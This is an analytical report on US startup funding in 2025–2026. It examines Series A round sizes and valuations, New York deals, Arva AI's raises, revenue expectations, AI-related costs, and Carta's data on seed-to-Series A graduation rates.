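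*Money chasing deals?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) also provides older evidence that plentiful money raises prices by itself. It covers more than 4,000 venture investments made between 1987 and 1995. When the money flowing into venture funds doubled, valuations of comparable companies rose by 7% to 21%, and the higher valuations didn't predict more success. On its own, an effect of that size would explain only a small part of an increase like Mirendil's, whose price rose at least fourfold in five months, but it fits the smaller rise in ordinary rounds better.

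Shares in companies that last raised money in the 2021 boom now sell at a 59.1% discount in private sales by existing shareholders, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). At that discount, a company worth $1 billion in 2021 would now be worth about $410 million. Most of the strongest companies of 2021 have since raised money again or gone public, so they aren't in this group. The discount shows how much investors can lose by paying a high price for a company that stalls, but it exaggerates the losses on 2021 investments as a whole.

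High prices don't necessarily mean investors are backing worse companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, compared US startups that first raised venture capital in busy and quiet periods between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until 2010. Busy periods were those in which more startups got funded. Startups from busy periods were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. This held even for the most experienced investors.

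To test whether the pattern arises because there are more good ideas in busy periods, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised a year or two earlier. Pension funds often set their buyout and venture allocations at the same time, so this money can reach startups for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. The pattern remained, which suggests that the extra money itself led investors to take bigger risks. Consistent with this, Howell, Lerner, Nanda and Townsend (2020) later found that venture-backed startups produced fewer and less influential patents in recessions, and that the drop was larger than at other companies.

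The same thing may not have happened at Series A in 2026. In the busy periods that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied, investors funded more startups, including odd ones they would otherwise have turned down. In 2026, investors put 60% more money into about the same number of Series A rounds. A startup with an unusual idea gains little from that if the extra money goes to companies that could have raised a round anyway. The study is more relevant to startups' first funding deals, since PitchBook expected a record of more than 7,000 of them in 2026, according to Garfinkle.

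The prices also depend on how fast the large AI companies keep growing, because those companies are the most likely buyers of AI startups and the main evidence that AI can earn as much as the prices require. Media reports cited by Xinhua put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. AI shares fell sharply on 4 December. Two flat months are too few to show that demand has stopped growing, but the Series A prices would be hard to justify if revenue stayed flat for longer.

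## What an ordinary startup needs to raise a Series A

The median Series A was $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026, and most of the founders who raised one are little known outside the industry. Investors expect more revenue than they did in 2021, although about a quarter of the startups that raise a Series A still have less than $1 million in revenue. AI tools have made software cheaper to write, but for companies that use a lot of compute, the savings are probably smaller than the extra cost of chips.

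### New York's rounds of April 2026

In April 2026, 21 New York startups raised a total of $606.3 million, according to *Series A* (2026), a monthly list from Tech:NYC, a group that promotes the city's technology companies. A year earlier, 30 startups had raised $356.4 million. The mean round therefore rose from about $12 million to $29 million. Tech:NYC gives slightly higher means of $13.7 million and $31.9 million, which correspond to 26 and 19 rounds, so it presumably left companies that didn't disclose an amount out of its means.

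Qubit Capital (2026) lists two unusually large rounds: $94 million for OpenFX, which moves money across borders using stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), and $85 million for Modus, an accounting firm built around AI. The table shows the April figures with and without these rounds, and the same measures for May.

| Month and source | Rounds with a known amount | Total | Mean |
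|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Tech:NYC | 26 | $356.4 million | $13.7 million |
| April 2026, Tech:NYC | 19 | $606.3 million | $31.9 million |
| April 2026, without OpenFX and Modus | 17 | $427.3 million | $25.1 million |
| April 2026, AlleyWatch | 21 | $394.7 million | $18.8 million |
| May 2025, Tech:NYC | 17 | $322.1 million | $18.9 million |
| May 2026, Tech:NYC | 15 | About $300 million | $20 million |

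OpenFX and Modus raised $179 million, 72% of the increase in the total. But they account for only 37% of the increase in the mean, because far fewer companies raised money in 2026. Even without those two, the mean was 83% higher than a year earlier.

AlleyWatch's lower total comes from *The AlleyWatch April 2026 New York Venture Capital Funding Report* (Chowdhury, 2026). Its largest Series A is $60 million, so it must exclude both OpenFX and Modus, which account for most of the $212 million difference from Tech:NYC's total. OpenFX arguably belongs in March, since PYMNTS's *OpenFX Raises $94 Million for Cross-Border Stablecoin Payments* dates the announcement to 31 March. The omission of Modus is harder to explain, because AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) included it in the second week of April. AlleyWatch may have placed the company in another city.

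April 2025 was also a weak month to compare with. The May edition of Tech:NYC's *Series A* (2026) shows a rise of only 6% from a year earlier. For April and May together, the mean rose 69%, from $15.8 million to $26.7 million, or 44% without OpenFX and Modus. New York's ordinary rounds got larger, but by much less than the increase in the April figures alone.

The rounds by industry give a better idea of what a typical company raised. Five healthcare startups raised $106 million, an average of about $21 million, according to Tech:NYC's newsletter (2026). Five finance companies raised at least $212 million, but OpenFX and Modus raised most of that, and the other three averaged about $11 million.

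OpenFX was well past the early stage when it raised its Series A. It had 105 employees and more than 100 institutional customers, and it was moving over $45 billion a year, according to CFOtech Asia's *OpenFX raises USD $94 million to speed cross-border payments* (2026). If it kept a tenth of one percent of those payments, its revenue would be over $45 million a year. It had grown to that size in only two years.

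Tech:NYC concludes from its April data that startups are raising large rounds earlier instead of starting with several small ones. The April companies had raised about $7 million each before their Series A, compared with $9.6 million a year earlier. But the May companies had raised about $10 million each, so the April drop may be due to chance.

### Arva AI: $3 million, then $20 million

Arva AI's round is much closer to the median. The company, which makes AI agents that do compliance work for banks, raised a $20 million Series A in November 2026, according to Chittum's newsletter.

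Before a bank opens an account for a business, it has to confirm that the business exists, find out who owns it and check the owners against sanctions lists. If a bakery's owner shares a name with somebody on such a list, an analyst would compare dates of birth, look at the bakery's website and perhaps ask the owner for another document. Arva's AI agents examine documents, search the web and write to the customer themselves, according to Finovate's *Arva AI and FairPlay Team Up to Help Financial Services Firms*. AIM Research's *Arva AI Secures $3M to Automate KYB Processes* reported that, at the seed stage, the company planned to automate low-risk and medium-risk cases, which would leave the most serious ones to people.

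The founders have relevant experience, though not the kind that would help them raise a billion dollars. According to Y Combinator's *Arva AI*, Rhim Shah led the financial-crime product team at Revolut Business, the business arm of a large online bank, and Oli Wales was lead product engineer at another startup. They started the company in 2024 and announced a $3 million seed round in January 2025 (Axios, 2025). Gradient, Google's fund for AI startups, led the round, and Y Combinator also invested.

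The Series A came 22 months later. Over that time, $3 million works out to about $1.6 million a year, enough for eight people at $200,000 each, including overheads. Arva either stayed very small, had revenue, or had other money it hadn't announced. It has not disclosed its revenue, but by early 2025 it had two named customers, Keep in Canada and Tola in the US.

Arthur Ventures led the Series A, and Gradient and Y Combinator invested again. Arthur Ventures isn't listed among the seed investors, so it probably had no earlier stake to protect when the price was set. Arva hasn't disclosed that price either. If Arva sold between 18% (Carta's median for software companies) and 21.3% (PitchBook's median for AI companies) of its shares, it was worth between $94 million and $111 million after the round.

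At $200,000 per person a year, $20 million would pay 50 people for two years. Arva will need some of them for work that AI coding tools don't speed up much. A bank has to convince its regulator that an automated system makes sound decisions, so Arva arranged for another company, FairPlay, to stress-test its agents and write documentation that regulators can use, according to RegTech Analyst's *Arva AI and FairPlay partner to advance agentic AI in finance*.

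### How much revenue investors expect

Wincek says that $1 million of ARR now gets a founder a decent seed round instead of a Series A. The best data on this come from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which has many startups as customers and can see their revenue. The data support her claim about the Series A, but not about seed rounds.

Median revenue at Series A rose by at least 75% between 2021 and 2025. *1M ARR No Longer Gets You Series A Meetings in 2025* (Walker, 2026) uses SVB's figures to put the median at about $1 million in 2021, $2.3 million in 2024 and $2.8 million in 2025. The venture firm CRV gives $2.5 million for 2025 and says this was 75% more than in 2021, which implies a 2021 median of about $1.4 million. CRV's figure for 2025 is probably the final one, because Walker wrote before SVB published its figures for the whole year.

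But investors were unusually easy to please in the boom year of 2021, so a comparison with 2018 or 2019 might show a smaller rise. Revenue also varies widely around the median. The middle half of companies have between $1 million and $6.5 million of revenue when they raise a Series A, according to SVB's *State of the Markets* (2026). A quarter therefore have less than $1 million, and some have none. These figures cover only companies that succeeded, and leave out those with $1 million of revenue that tried and failed.

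The figures for seed rounds fit Wincek's account less well. *Seed Rounds Close at Zero ARR and at 3.6 Million ARR* (Walker, 2026) reports that median revenue at Series A is 11.3 times the median at seed. If the Series A median is $2.5 million, the seed median is about $220,000. Many startups raise a seed round with little or no revenue. Wincek did say a "decent" seed, and a company with $1 million of revenue can presumably raise a larger one on better terms, but most founders don't need nearly that much revenue to raise a seed round.

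A growing company's ARR is also higher than its revenue over the past year. If a startup's monthly revenue rises steadily from $100,000 to $350,000 over a year, it earns $2.7 million in that year but ends with ARR of $4.2 million. SaaStr, a site for founders of software companies, describes SVB's figure as trailing revenue, meaning revenue already earned. SVB's median of $2.5 million is therefore consistent with CRV's advice that a competitive Series A for business software starts at $2 million to $5 million of ARR. If Wincek's old threshold of $1 million was ARR, SVB's data also understate the change.

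Growth matters as well as size. In June 2026, an investor wrote that he had turned down a founder whose ARR was growing from $1.5 million to $5 million in a year, because this was no longer good enough for a Series A. One investor's refusal is weak evidence of what the whole market requires. Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, replied that the decision could be reasonable for someone who had already met several companies growing at that rate, but other funds should be pleased to have less competition for the rest.

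Median revenue at Series A can rise without investors becoming stricter. If every startup's revenue doubled, the median would double too, even if investors chose the same companies. Some evidence suggests that startups' revenue has risen. The second-half edition of SVB's *State of the Markets* (2026) reports that companies founded in 2022 had median revenue of $5.6 million after four years, which SVB calls the fastest growth on record. Earlier companies had usually reached $2 million to $3 million by that age.

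SVB's previous edition found the opposite for young companies. According to SaaStr, the growth rate that put a seed-stage company in the top quarter fell from about 960% a year in 2021 to 320%. A company with the median seed revenue reaches the Series A median in about a year at 960% growth, compared with about 20 months at 320%. The two findings cover different companies and partly different periods. The figure for companies founded in 2022 may also leave out those that have already closed, and growth may have picked up in 2026. Still, the revenue needed rose relative to what young companies could earn through 2025, so investors have probably become stricter with companies that lack famous founders or an exciting AI product.

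### What AI adds to costs and what it saves

A startup's largest cost is usually pay. In May, Tech:NYC's newsletter advertised a software engineering job at one Series A company for $180,000 to $220,000 a year and a senior engineering job at another for up to $300,000. Both also offered shares. Y Combinator's *Arva AI* lists a New York job at $150,000 to $230,000 and two in London at £80,000 to £120,000, all requiring at least three years' experience. At $1.30 to the pound, the London jobs pay about a third less, although the roles may not be the same.

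Wincek attributes some of the expense to San Francisco. According to SaaStr, it is the only major US technology centre where the number of new companies has grown since 2022. Its startups are therefore competing for the same engineers. Rent is a much smaller expense than pay. Even at $1,000 per desk per month, an office for 20 people would cost $240,000 a year, about as much as one engineer.

Memory prices had more than doubled in a year, according to Gartner, but the increase affects most startups indirectly, through the price of cloud computing. If memory made up 30% of a server's cost, a doubling of memory prices would raise that cost by 30%. A cloud company that passed on the whole increase would charge a software startup $390,000 for computing that used to cost $300,000, and the extra $90,000 is less than half an engineer's salary. A robotics company that puts $500 of memory in each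 machine would pay at least $500 more per machine.

AI tools reduce the number of people a startup needs. In *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026), Andy Triedman of Theory Ventures said that many young companies now generate revenue more efficiently than earlier ones did. Carta found that small teams were becoming more common and that startups' headcount had almost stopped growing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The timing suggests that AI contributed, but venture funding also fell sharply in the same period, which would have slowed hiring anyway.

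Whether a startup gains or loses overall depends mostly on how much compute it uses. The table uses invented figures for three companies that would each spend $6 million a year on pay without AI tools. It assumes that the tools cut this spending by 25% and that the price of compute rises by 50%.

| Company | Compute before the price rise | Saved on pay | Added compute cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
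| Sells ordinary software | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $0.25 million | Saves $1.25 million |
| Runs an AI model for its customers all day | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None |
| Trains its own large models | $60 million | $1.5 million | $30 million | Pays $28.5 million more |

On these assumptions, a company comes out ahead if it spends less than half as much on compute as on pay, as most ordinary software companies do. A company like Arva could be near the middle row because its agents use compute for every case they review, but it could move simple decisions to a cheaper model such as Jev. A company that trains large models has no comparable way to cut its compute spending, and expensive compute explains its large round much better than it explains an accounting startup's.

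Spending data are less favourable to AI companies than Triedman's account. The median AI company at Series A spends $5.00 of its cash for each extra dollar of revenue, compared with $3.60 for other companies, according to SaaStr's summary of SVB's figures for 2025. At Series B, AI companies also have less revenue per employee. AI tools may still save these companies money that they then spend on salespeople or free trials. Ian Sigalow of the venture firm Greycroft told SVB that the markets are new and companies want to win them.

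Those spending rates help explain the size of an ordinary round. SVB's median company has $2.5 million of revenue at Series A and $6 million at Series B, so it has to add $3.5 million. At $5.00 per dollar of added revenue, an AI company would need $17.5 million, almost exactly PitchBook's median round. A non-AI company would need $12.6 million. The match is partly luck, since the figures come from different sources and years, but it suggests that a typical Series A is only about enough to reach the next round.

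Some companies raise more than they need because investors offer it. Auxia, which makes AI software for marketing teams, raised $23.5 million in a combined seed and Series A. Its chief executive, Sandeep Menon, told Dowd that the company had planned to raise less but took "a little bit of extra capital" because investor demand was strong.

### Valuations with and without AI

In the first quarter of 2026, the median Series A valuation was about $300 million for companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on, and $55 million for startups outside AI. Carta, which published both figures, calls the two groups "not comparable markets".

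Most AI companies are much closer to the $55 million than to the $300 million. In April, Walker (2026), in *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B*, reported a median valuation of $90 million for AI software companies over the previous six months. In July, Walker put the median for all software companies at $80 million after the round. The median round was $14.4 million for 18% of the company.

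Founders and investors often start with how much money the company needs. If investors expect about 18% of the company in return, a $14.4 million round implies a valuation of $80 million ($14.4 million divided by 0.18). Triedman told Dowd that this is what has been driving up prices. The table applies the same 18% to Carta's other medians, assuming they too include the new money.

| Type of company | Median valuation | Money raised for 18% | Stake sold to raise $20 million |
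|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | $300 million | $54 million | 6.7% |
| AI software | $90 million | $16.2 million | 22% |
| All software | $80 million | $14.4 million | 25% |
| Outside AI | $55 million | $9.9 million | 36% |

At the median valuation, a non-AI founder would have to sell more than a third of the company to raise as much as Arva did. Most would raise about $10 million instead. The valuation gap at the top partly reflects the cost of chips. A lab that needs $54 million for compute will be valued at $300 million if investors accept an 18% stake, but that valuation is little evidence that its business is five times as promising as a non-AI startup's.

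High valuations also make hiring easier. To give an engineer shares worth $200,000, a company valued at $300 million gives up 0.07% of its equity, while one valued at $55 million gives up 0.36%. Non-AI startups, which have less cash to offer engineers, therefore also have to give up more equity to compete for them.

The difference in valuation between AI companies and others has probably widened. Gunderson Dettmer's *2025 Venture Capital Report* found that AI companies' median pre-money valuations were 1.2 to 1.5 times others' from seed to Series C. In 2026 they were roughly double those of other companies at Series A, according to The Next Web's report of PitchBook's figures. Gunderson Dettmer is a law firm whose clients may not be typical, so the increase could be smaller than it looks.

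Prices have risen fastest for a small group at the top. Walker and Neville (2026) reported in *Carta Data Minute* that the most expensive 5% of Series A companies on Carta were each valued at more than half a billion dollars in the second quarter. Walker suggested that the largest funds may be competing for a few founders with impressive careers, which would leave many good companies to other investors. High prices outside that group are not limited to AI companies. Fenwick's *Venture Beacon* (2026), which also uses Carta's data, found that hardware, gaming and cryptocurrency companies had some of the largest rounds and valuations, while those of healthcare and consumer companies were more moderate.

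The gap gives founders a strong reason to describe their companies as AI companies, especially because SVB finds that AI startups get higher valuations with less revenue than others. SVB estimates that two in five companies claiming to use AI exaggerate their technology. If databases classify companies by those descriptions, the AI median includes many fairly ordinary software companies, and the premium for companies with real AI technology could be larger than the published figures.

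## Seed-stage companies and their odds of reaching a Series A

About 1,200 US startups raise a Series A each year, and a startup's odds of doing so depend on how many others are trying. Carta tracks startups from their seed round and calculates the share that go on to raise a Series A, called the graduation rate. Only 24% of the startups that raised a seed round in 2022 had raised a Series A by November 2025 (Walker, 2025, *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A*). The odds got much worse after 2021 but now seem to be recovering, as startups that raised seed money in 2024 have done better so far.

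### Comparing startups at the same age

Walker covers 13,466 startups. About 60% of those that raised seed rounds from 2016 to 2018 had raised a Series A, compared with 51% of those from 2020. The 60% is probably a little high, because Carta was young then and its customers were less typical. A bigger problem is that the 2020 startups had about five years to raise a Series A, while the 2022 startups had only about three.

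Recent groups look worse in such a comparison even if nothing has changed. Suppose that every year's startups have the same odds: 10% raise a Series A within one year, 24% within two, 34% within three and 40% within four. At the end of 2025, the figures would look like this:

| Seed round raised at the end of | Time since then | Share with a Series A |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 years | 40% |
| 2022 | 3 years | 34% |
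| 2023 | 2 years | 24% |
| 2024 | 1 year | 10% |

Carta also compares startups at the same length of time after their seed rounds, because the last column alone makes it look as if the odds have fallen by three quarters. The next table combines figures from *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation* (Walker, 2025) and *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026).

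| Seed round raised in | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | – | 32.6% | – |
| First quarter of 2021 | – | 32.7% | – |
| 2022 | – | – | About 25% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 12.9% | – | – |

Seed-stage startups from early 2021 were more likely to reach a Series A within two years than those from 2022 were within three, so the decline is not just a result of newer startups having had less time. By February 2026, no quarterly group since the third quarter of 2021 had a Series A rate of 30% or more. That includes the 2023 groups, the oldest of which had had about three years.

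The 12.9% for late 2024 is the highest one-year rate in three years. Carta's *Recent Seed Cohorts Are Graduating to Series A Faster* (Walker, 2025) also shows the 2024 startups ahead of the 2023 ones at the same age. But a one-year rate counts only the fastest companies, so it could be rising because investors are rushing to fund a few exciting startups, even if the odds for the rest have barely improved.

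Some of the 2022 startups will still raise a Series A, but they are unlikely to catch up with the 2020 startups. About 51% of the 2020 startups had raised one after about five years, roughly 18 percentage points more than the late-2019 group had reached after two. If the 2022 startups gained another 18 points, they would end at about 43%. That estimate is generous because the 18-point gain includes the third year, which the 2022 startups have already completed.

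These rates also depend on how rounds are labeled. Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026 Report* (2026), which uses Carta's data, names each round after the class of shares in the company's charter. If Walker's figures work the same way, a startup that raises another $8 million and calls the shares "Seed-2" does not count as having graduated. Investors now expect more revenue at Series A, so more startups may be raising a second seed round first, which could explain part of the decline.

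### How long startups wait

The median startup that raised a Series A in the fourth quarter of 2025 did so 1.9 years after its seed round (Walker, 2026, *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*). The wait grew after 2021 but is now falling back into the 18 to 24 months that founders traditionally plan for. Fenwick still describes the wait as long by historical standards.

The median wait for a Series A can fall even as older startups' prospects worsen, because it leaves out every company still waiting. Suppose nine startups raise a Series A in one quarter, three of them after 1.5 years, three after 2.5 and three after four. The median is 2.5 years. If investors then pass over the four-year-old companies and fund three more young ones, the median falls to 1.5 years, while the older companies go without a Series A. Walker thinks something like this is happening, with investors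 preferring new AI startups to companies that raised their seed money four years ago.

The wait matters because a startup can run out of seed money before it raises a Series A. Walker reported in July that the median seed round for software companies on Carta was $4.1 million in the first half of 2026. A startup spending $180,000 a month more than it earns would use that up in 23 months, almost exactly the median wait. To make the money last four years, it would have to keep its losses to about $85,000 a month.

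### What happens to the others

A startup that can't raise a Series A often asks its existing investors for a smaller amount to keep going. This is called a bridge or extension round, which Fenwick defines as any round after the first in the same series. In 2025, 38% of Series A rounds were bridge rounds, according to Sourcery's *Carta's VC Fund Performance Report*. Those companies had already raised a Series A, so the rate for seed-stage companies could be quite different.

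Seed funds may have less money for such rescues than they used to. Investors tend to hold back about half of a fund for later investments in companies they have already backed, according to Hagar (2026), writing for SSTI, an organisation that promotes technology-based economic development. But the seed investor Moxxie Ventures now puts 60% to 70% of its capital into first investments, up from 50% (Pipeline Road, 2026). In a $100 million fund, that change would cut the reserve from $50 million to between $30 million and $40 million, so more startups would get a first investment but each would be less likely to get a second.

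Other companies try to become profitable on their seed money alone, which founders call seed-strapping. AI tools should make this easier. Walker doubts that seed-strapping was ever as common as people think, and says many founders who planned to do it ended up trying to raise more money.

The rest are acquired or shut down. There is little reliable data on how often each happens. In *Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates* (Walker, 2026), Carta's head of insights uses a 50% failure rate for seed startups, but only as an illustration. Startups that raise smaller seed rounds seem to fail more often. The podcast description for Product Market Fit Show's *Q3 2025 w/Carta* says that startups with seed rounds in the lowest quarter were failing at twice the rate, presumably compared with the others. These startups have less money and so less time to find customers, but investors may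 also have given them less because they already looked weaker.

Some startups that never raise a Series A still succeed. One that sold for $50 million within a year of its seed round would lower the graduation rate as much as one that shut down, even though its founders and investors might be delighted with the sale.

Raising a Series A doesn't make the next round much easier. Walker found that seed, Series A and Series B companies have similar chances of reaching the next stage within two years. According to Sourcery, 21.5% of companies that raised a Series A in 2022 had raised a Series B after three years, compared with 52.1% of those from 2020. Only 15% of startups that raised seed money in 2020 had got past Series A by November 2025.

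### The fall in seed funding

Neville reported that seed funding on Carta fell from $6.5 billion in the first half of 2025 to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. One very large round and late reporting could account for all of this 42% drop.

Seed funding jumped to $4 billion in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of a single outlier, according to Carta. Carta didn't name the company, but the largest seed round of 2025 was $2 billion for the AI lab Thinking Machines Lab, according to Pipeline Road. If that round was the outlier, seed funding without it fell by only 16%.

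Late entries will also raise the 2026 figure. For the first half of 2025, Carta had counted $46.9 billion of funding across all stages by that August, and by July 2026 its count for the same six months was $56.5 billion, or 20% higher. Part of the increase probably came from new customers, which bring their funding histories with them. If the seed total for 2026 grows by the same 20%, the fall disappears:

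| Seed funding on Carta | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $6.5 billion | $3.8 billion | –42% |
| Without a $2 billion outlier | $4.5 billion | $3.8 billion | –16% |
| With 20% of late entries as well | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion | Almost none |

The 20% is for all stages, and Carta may have changed its definitions in between, so the last row is only a rough guide. (The same adjustment would turn Carta's flat Series A total into a rise of about a fifth, still well below Crunchbase's 60%.)

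The evidence for fewer seed rounds is stronger. An analysis of Crunchbase's US data, published on CryptoRank, found that both the number of rounds between $200,000 and $5 million and the money raised in them fell by roughly 20% in a year. At the pre-seed stage, where startups raise their first money, the number of SAFEs and convertible notes on Carta fell 22%, from 14,825 in the second quarter of 2025 to just over 11,500 a year later, according to Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026). The total raised barely changed, so the average investment rose from about $217,000 to $277,000. One startup can issue a dozen SAFEs or notes, so the number of companies raising money may have fallen by more or less than 22%.

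Hagar found an even steeper drop in PitchBook's data. US deals below $100 million at all stages fell from 2,721 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1,486 in the first quarter of 2026, and seed deals fell by a third in one quarter. Both declines will shrink as late-reported deals are added. PitchBook expected a record number of first funding deals in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Hagar's count unless many of those deals are too small or too poorly documented for Hagar to include.

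Larger seed rounds have become more common. Startups raised more than 20 seed rounds of at least $50 million in 2025, and over 300 between $10 million and $50 million, according to Pipeline Road. Valuations at the top have risen even faster. The top 5% of seed companies on Carta were valued at $200.4 million or more in the second quarter of 2026, up from $72.2 million a year earlier, Walker found.

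A very high seed valuation can make the Series A harder to raise. The median software company was valued at $80 million after its Series A in the first half of 2026. A startup valued at $200 million after its seed round would have to be worth at least that much before its Series A, or two and a half times the median, to avoid selling shares at a lower price.

### Will fewer seed rounds mean better odds?

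If the number of Series A rounds stays the same and fewer startups raise seed money, those that do should have better odds of reaching a Series A. But their odds may improve less than the graduation rate suggests.

Suppose 4,000 startups raise seed rounds each year and 1,200 later raise a Series A, a graduation rate of 30%. The 3,000 with larger seed rounds have a 35% chance of reaching a Series A, while the 1,000 with the smallest rounds have a 15% chance. If investors stop making 800 of those smallest seed investments and there are still 1,200 Series A rounds, the graduation rate rises to 37.5%.

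But the 800 missing startups would have raised only 120 Series A rounds. The other 3,200 would have raised 1,080 anyway, a rate of 33.75%. Their odds have therefore improved by less than four points, about half the rise in the graduation rate. The other half comes from removing startups that were unlikely to raise a Series A. The better results for 2024 could partly reflect the same effect, if seed investors had already become more selective by then.

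Any benefit will also take time. The median wait between a seed round and a Series A is 1.9 years, so startups that raised seed rounds in the first half of 2026 will mostly look for a Series A in 2028. Until then, founders seeking a Series A will compete with startups that raised seed rounds from 2023 to 2025 and some that raised them in 2021 and 2022, though the older ones are weak competitors because investors have little interest in them.

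The number of Series A rounds might also fall. Carta reports that startups on its platform closed 4,859 rounds of all kinds in 2025, the fewest in at least six years and 41% below 2021. If investors are funding fewer companies at every stage, fewer seed startups could end up competing for fewer Series A rounds, with no improvement in their odds.

### Which companies are losing ground

The clearest differences are between industries. The table uses Neville's figures, which cover all stages.

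| Industry on Carta | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion | +83% |
| Hardware | $8.6 billion | $14.3 billion | +66% |
| Software sold by subscription | About $24 billion | About $24 billion | None |
| Medical devices | $1.7 billion | $585 million | –66% |
| Advertising technology | $335 million | $65 million | –81% |

Late entries are unlikely to make up for the drop in medical device funding, since another 20% would bring the total only to about $700 million. Advertising technology is so small a sector that one or two large rounds in 2025 could explain its fall. Pharmaceutical and healthcare technology companies also raised less than a year earlier.

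Total funding for software was steady, but companies with AI raised much more than those without it. Carta reports that AI startups raised 83% of the money that went to subscription software companies on its platform in the first quarter. If that share held for the whole half-year, the rest raised only about $4 billion combined.

The data on graduation rates by industry is older. Carta's *What Percent of Priced Seed Startups Make It to Series A* compares startups that raised seed rounds in 2020 and 2021 by the share that reached a Series A within two years. That share fell from 44% to 22.6% in financial technology, from 39.6% to 16.4% in biotech and from 37.2% to 17% in subscription software. It fell less in hardware, consumer products and health technology. The analysis appears to date from 2023, before startups that raised seed rounds late in 2021 had reached the two-year mark, so it probably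 exaggerates the decline.

Startups in the West receive 68% of pre-seed funding, according to Carta's *Data Desk*, citing Carta's report for the third quarter of 2026. Those in the Northeast, the Midwest and the South share the other 32%. Western startups may raise more each, so the West's share of startups could be smaller than its share of funding. Still, the figure suggests that most of the best-funded candidates for a Series A in 2028 will be in the West.

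The Northeast's share of later-stage funding has been growing. According to Carta, the region's startups raised 24.8% of all the money on its platform in 2025 and 33.1% in the fourth quarter. But in New York, fewer startups raised a Series A in April 2026 than a year earlier, even though the total amount raised went up.

Carta doesn't break these graduation rates down by founders' sex, so they can't show whether companies founded by women have fared worse than others.

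### Too many startups or too little money

The low graduation rates could mean that investors funded too many startups in 2021 and 2022, or that they are now underfunding good companies. Walker sees some merit in both views, since the next round may have been too easy to raise in 2020 and 2021, but picking winners so early could work against venture capital's purpose of funding innovation.

hsep's newsletter *The 15% Truth*, citing Crunchbase, reports that seed rounds grew by about 33% over several years while the number of Series A rounds fell by nearly 10%. If there were 300 seed rounds for every 100 Series A rounds at the start, there would now be 399 for every 90, and the ratio of Series A to seed rounds would have fallen from 33% to 23%. It would still have fallen to 25% if the number of Series A rounds had stayed at 100, so the extra seed rounds account for about three quarters of the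 ratio's decline. These figures are second-hand, and Crunchbase's count of Series A rounds has been steady since 2023, so most of the fall in that count must have come earlier.

That supports the view that investors funded too many startups, but the extra ones weren't necessarily bad. When a third more companies compete for the same number of rounds, some good ones will miss out even if investors choose carefully. The startups of 2022 were also unlucky to raise money in a falling market just before the AI boom, and many had built products that investors soon found less exciting.

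A more optimistic explanation is that some startups no longer need a Series A. To explain the whole gap between the 2022 startups' 25% and the 33% that earlier startups reached in two years, 8 in every 100 of the 2022 startups would have to be able to raise a Series A and choose not to. That would be about a quarter of those able to raise one. Given Walker's doubts about seed-strapping, this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

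Overfunding in 2021 and 2022 is therefore probably the main reason so few of those startups have raised a Series A. It is a much weaker explanation for the disappearance of small seed rounds in 2026, when seed valuations are at a record and the largest funds have more money than ever. Walker would like more "odd, weird, off-the-radar founders" to get a chance, and research by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf on startups first funded in busy periods gives some reason to agree. If investors stop backing such founders, a graduation rate can't measure the loss, because it includes only startups that raised seed money.
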